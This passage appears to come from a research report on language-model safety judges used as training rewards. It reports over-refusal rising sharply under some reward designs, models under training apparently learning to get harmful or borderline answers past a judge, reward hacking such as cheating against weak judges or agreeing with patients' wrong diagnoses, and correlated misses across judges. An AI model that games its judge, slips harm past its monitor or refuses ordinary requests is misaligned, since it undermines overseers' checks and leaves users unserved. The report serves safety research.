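| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Rounded | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Probability, with stronger judge for uncertain answers | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 17.0% / 26.2% |
| Probability, with helpfulness score | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |

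The probability reward made the model safer but much less helpful on general requests, where its average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts restored helpfulness without making the model less safe, though the Qwen model regained only most of what it had lost.

Over-refusal remains unsolved. With the probability reward, it rose from 18% to 48% in one Qwen run and to 77% in the other. The final figures also depend heavily on when training stops. In one of the Llama runs with that reward, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300, a bigger difference than most differences between designs.

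### Judges kept out of training

A judge's own figures leave out the harm it misses, so they can't be used to check its reliability. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how misleading such figures can be. A small model solved maths problems, a stronger model checked its answers and replaced those it rejected, and the small model then trained on the replacements. The checker's verdicts put the share of delivered answers that were wrong at about 3% throughout, but the true share ranged from 14% to 32% because the training was making the small model worse. This was a single run on maths, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

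Evaluating with a different judge is of limited help because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Lee and colleagues' offline check, two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each missed about half of Jev's 30 confident misses. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. The overlap also persists under training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in the reward lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges that the model had never trained against lost 30% to 34%.

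Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges that a panel of $n$ is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim made a panel of ten judges from five open models, each with two styles of prompt. With a correlation of 0.21, the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were worth only 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average of the three on their own. A larger mix of leading and open models reached 71%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared errors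 before relying on a panel's agreement.

Outside judges can still catch a problem. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard in the reward, Qwen3Guard found no increase in confidently passed harm. The other outside judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, found an increase in both runs. The increase was statistically clear in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers. Safety judges had disagreed in much the same way about Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Lee and colleagues would have missed the warning if they had used only Qwen3Guard, but nobody checked those answers by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right.

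General benchmarks are a weaker safeguard. Williams and colleagues found that their most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of flattery and toxicity. When they mixed safety data into the training, the scores improved even where the harmful behaviour remained.

### What people thought of the missed answers

Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. In the final human labels, eight of the 60 (13.3%) were harmful. By that standard, Qwen3Guard had overstated the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed seven- to ninefold.

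The human labels are also not very reliable. The two annotators agreed on about 85% of the answers, but most answers were harmless, and their agreement beyond chance was low (a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They never both labeled the same confident miss harmful. When they disagreed, the final label was the one a designated annotator had given. If one harmful label had been enough, the share would have been 33.3%.

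The audit makes the evidence for escape under the rounded reward harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues did not audit those runs. According to both outside judges, Jev was missing more harmful answers, so the model's answers probably did change. But if people would call most of those answers harmless, the model may have learned to write borderline answers instead of dangerous ones. A few hundred human labels from the start and end of the rounded runs, preferably from more than two annotators, would help settle this.

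Human testing can also catch faults that nobody thought to measure. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. A company can't hold back every model that feels slightly wrong to someone, but it can investigate such vague impressions.

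### Sending uncertain answers to a stronger judge

Passing a judge's uncertain cases to a second judge works well on fixed test sets. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. But no model was being trained against the judges, and the routing was less reliable on pairs designed to mislead through style.

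In Lee and colleagues' training runs, the stronger judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. Among the audited answers that Jev was unsure about, it caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. That would explain why, in the table of Llama runs, adding this judge sharply raised over-refusal without clearly improving safety. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the same answers, catching eight harmful ones and wrongly flagging eight harmless ones, but Lee and colleagues did not train with it.

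A stronger second judge may still miss harmful answers that the first judge confidently passes. Lee and colleagues tested three models as the second judge on the ten confidently passed answers that human annotators had labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. The sample is tiny and the annotators disagreed about these answers, so the result doesn't prove that stronger judges miss such harm. But it is consistent with a larger study by Rao and Callison-Burch, who compared judges on essays, dialogues and other graded texts. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

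How well a judge's confidence predicts its errors also depends on its input. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports that Jev's confidence predicted its own errors well, but was hardly better than guessing when the error came from an out-of-date summary in its input. Jev almost never passed a question on when given the option.

A measure of uncertainty that grows as a pair of answers becomes less like the reward model's training data might do better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used one in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, and sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge gave better training results than sending the same number at random. This could matter for a veto because training may lead the model to write answers unlike those in the judge's training data, and the judge can assign such answers a confident probability and still be wrong. But the method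 needs pairs of answers, so Lee and colleagues could not apply it directly to Jev, which scores one answer at a time.

The more expensive alternative is to use a strong judge for every answer. Wong and colleagues compared four language models as judges in their programming task. All four were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, and the models trained against them cheated less. Giving the judge time to reason helped one of the two models they tried and made the other worse.

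They also tested a stronger judge in a medical chat task, where the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier training questions together cut this agreement by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, without making the medical answers less accurate. Each of the three changes contributed.
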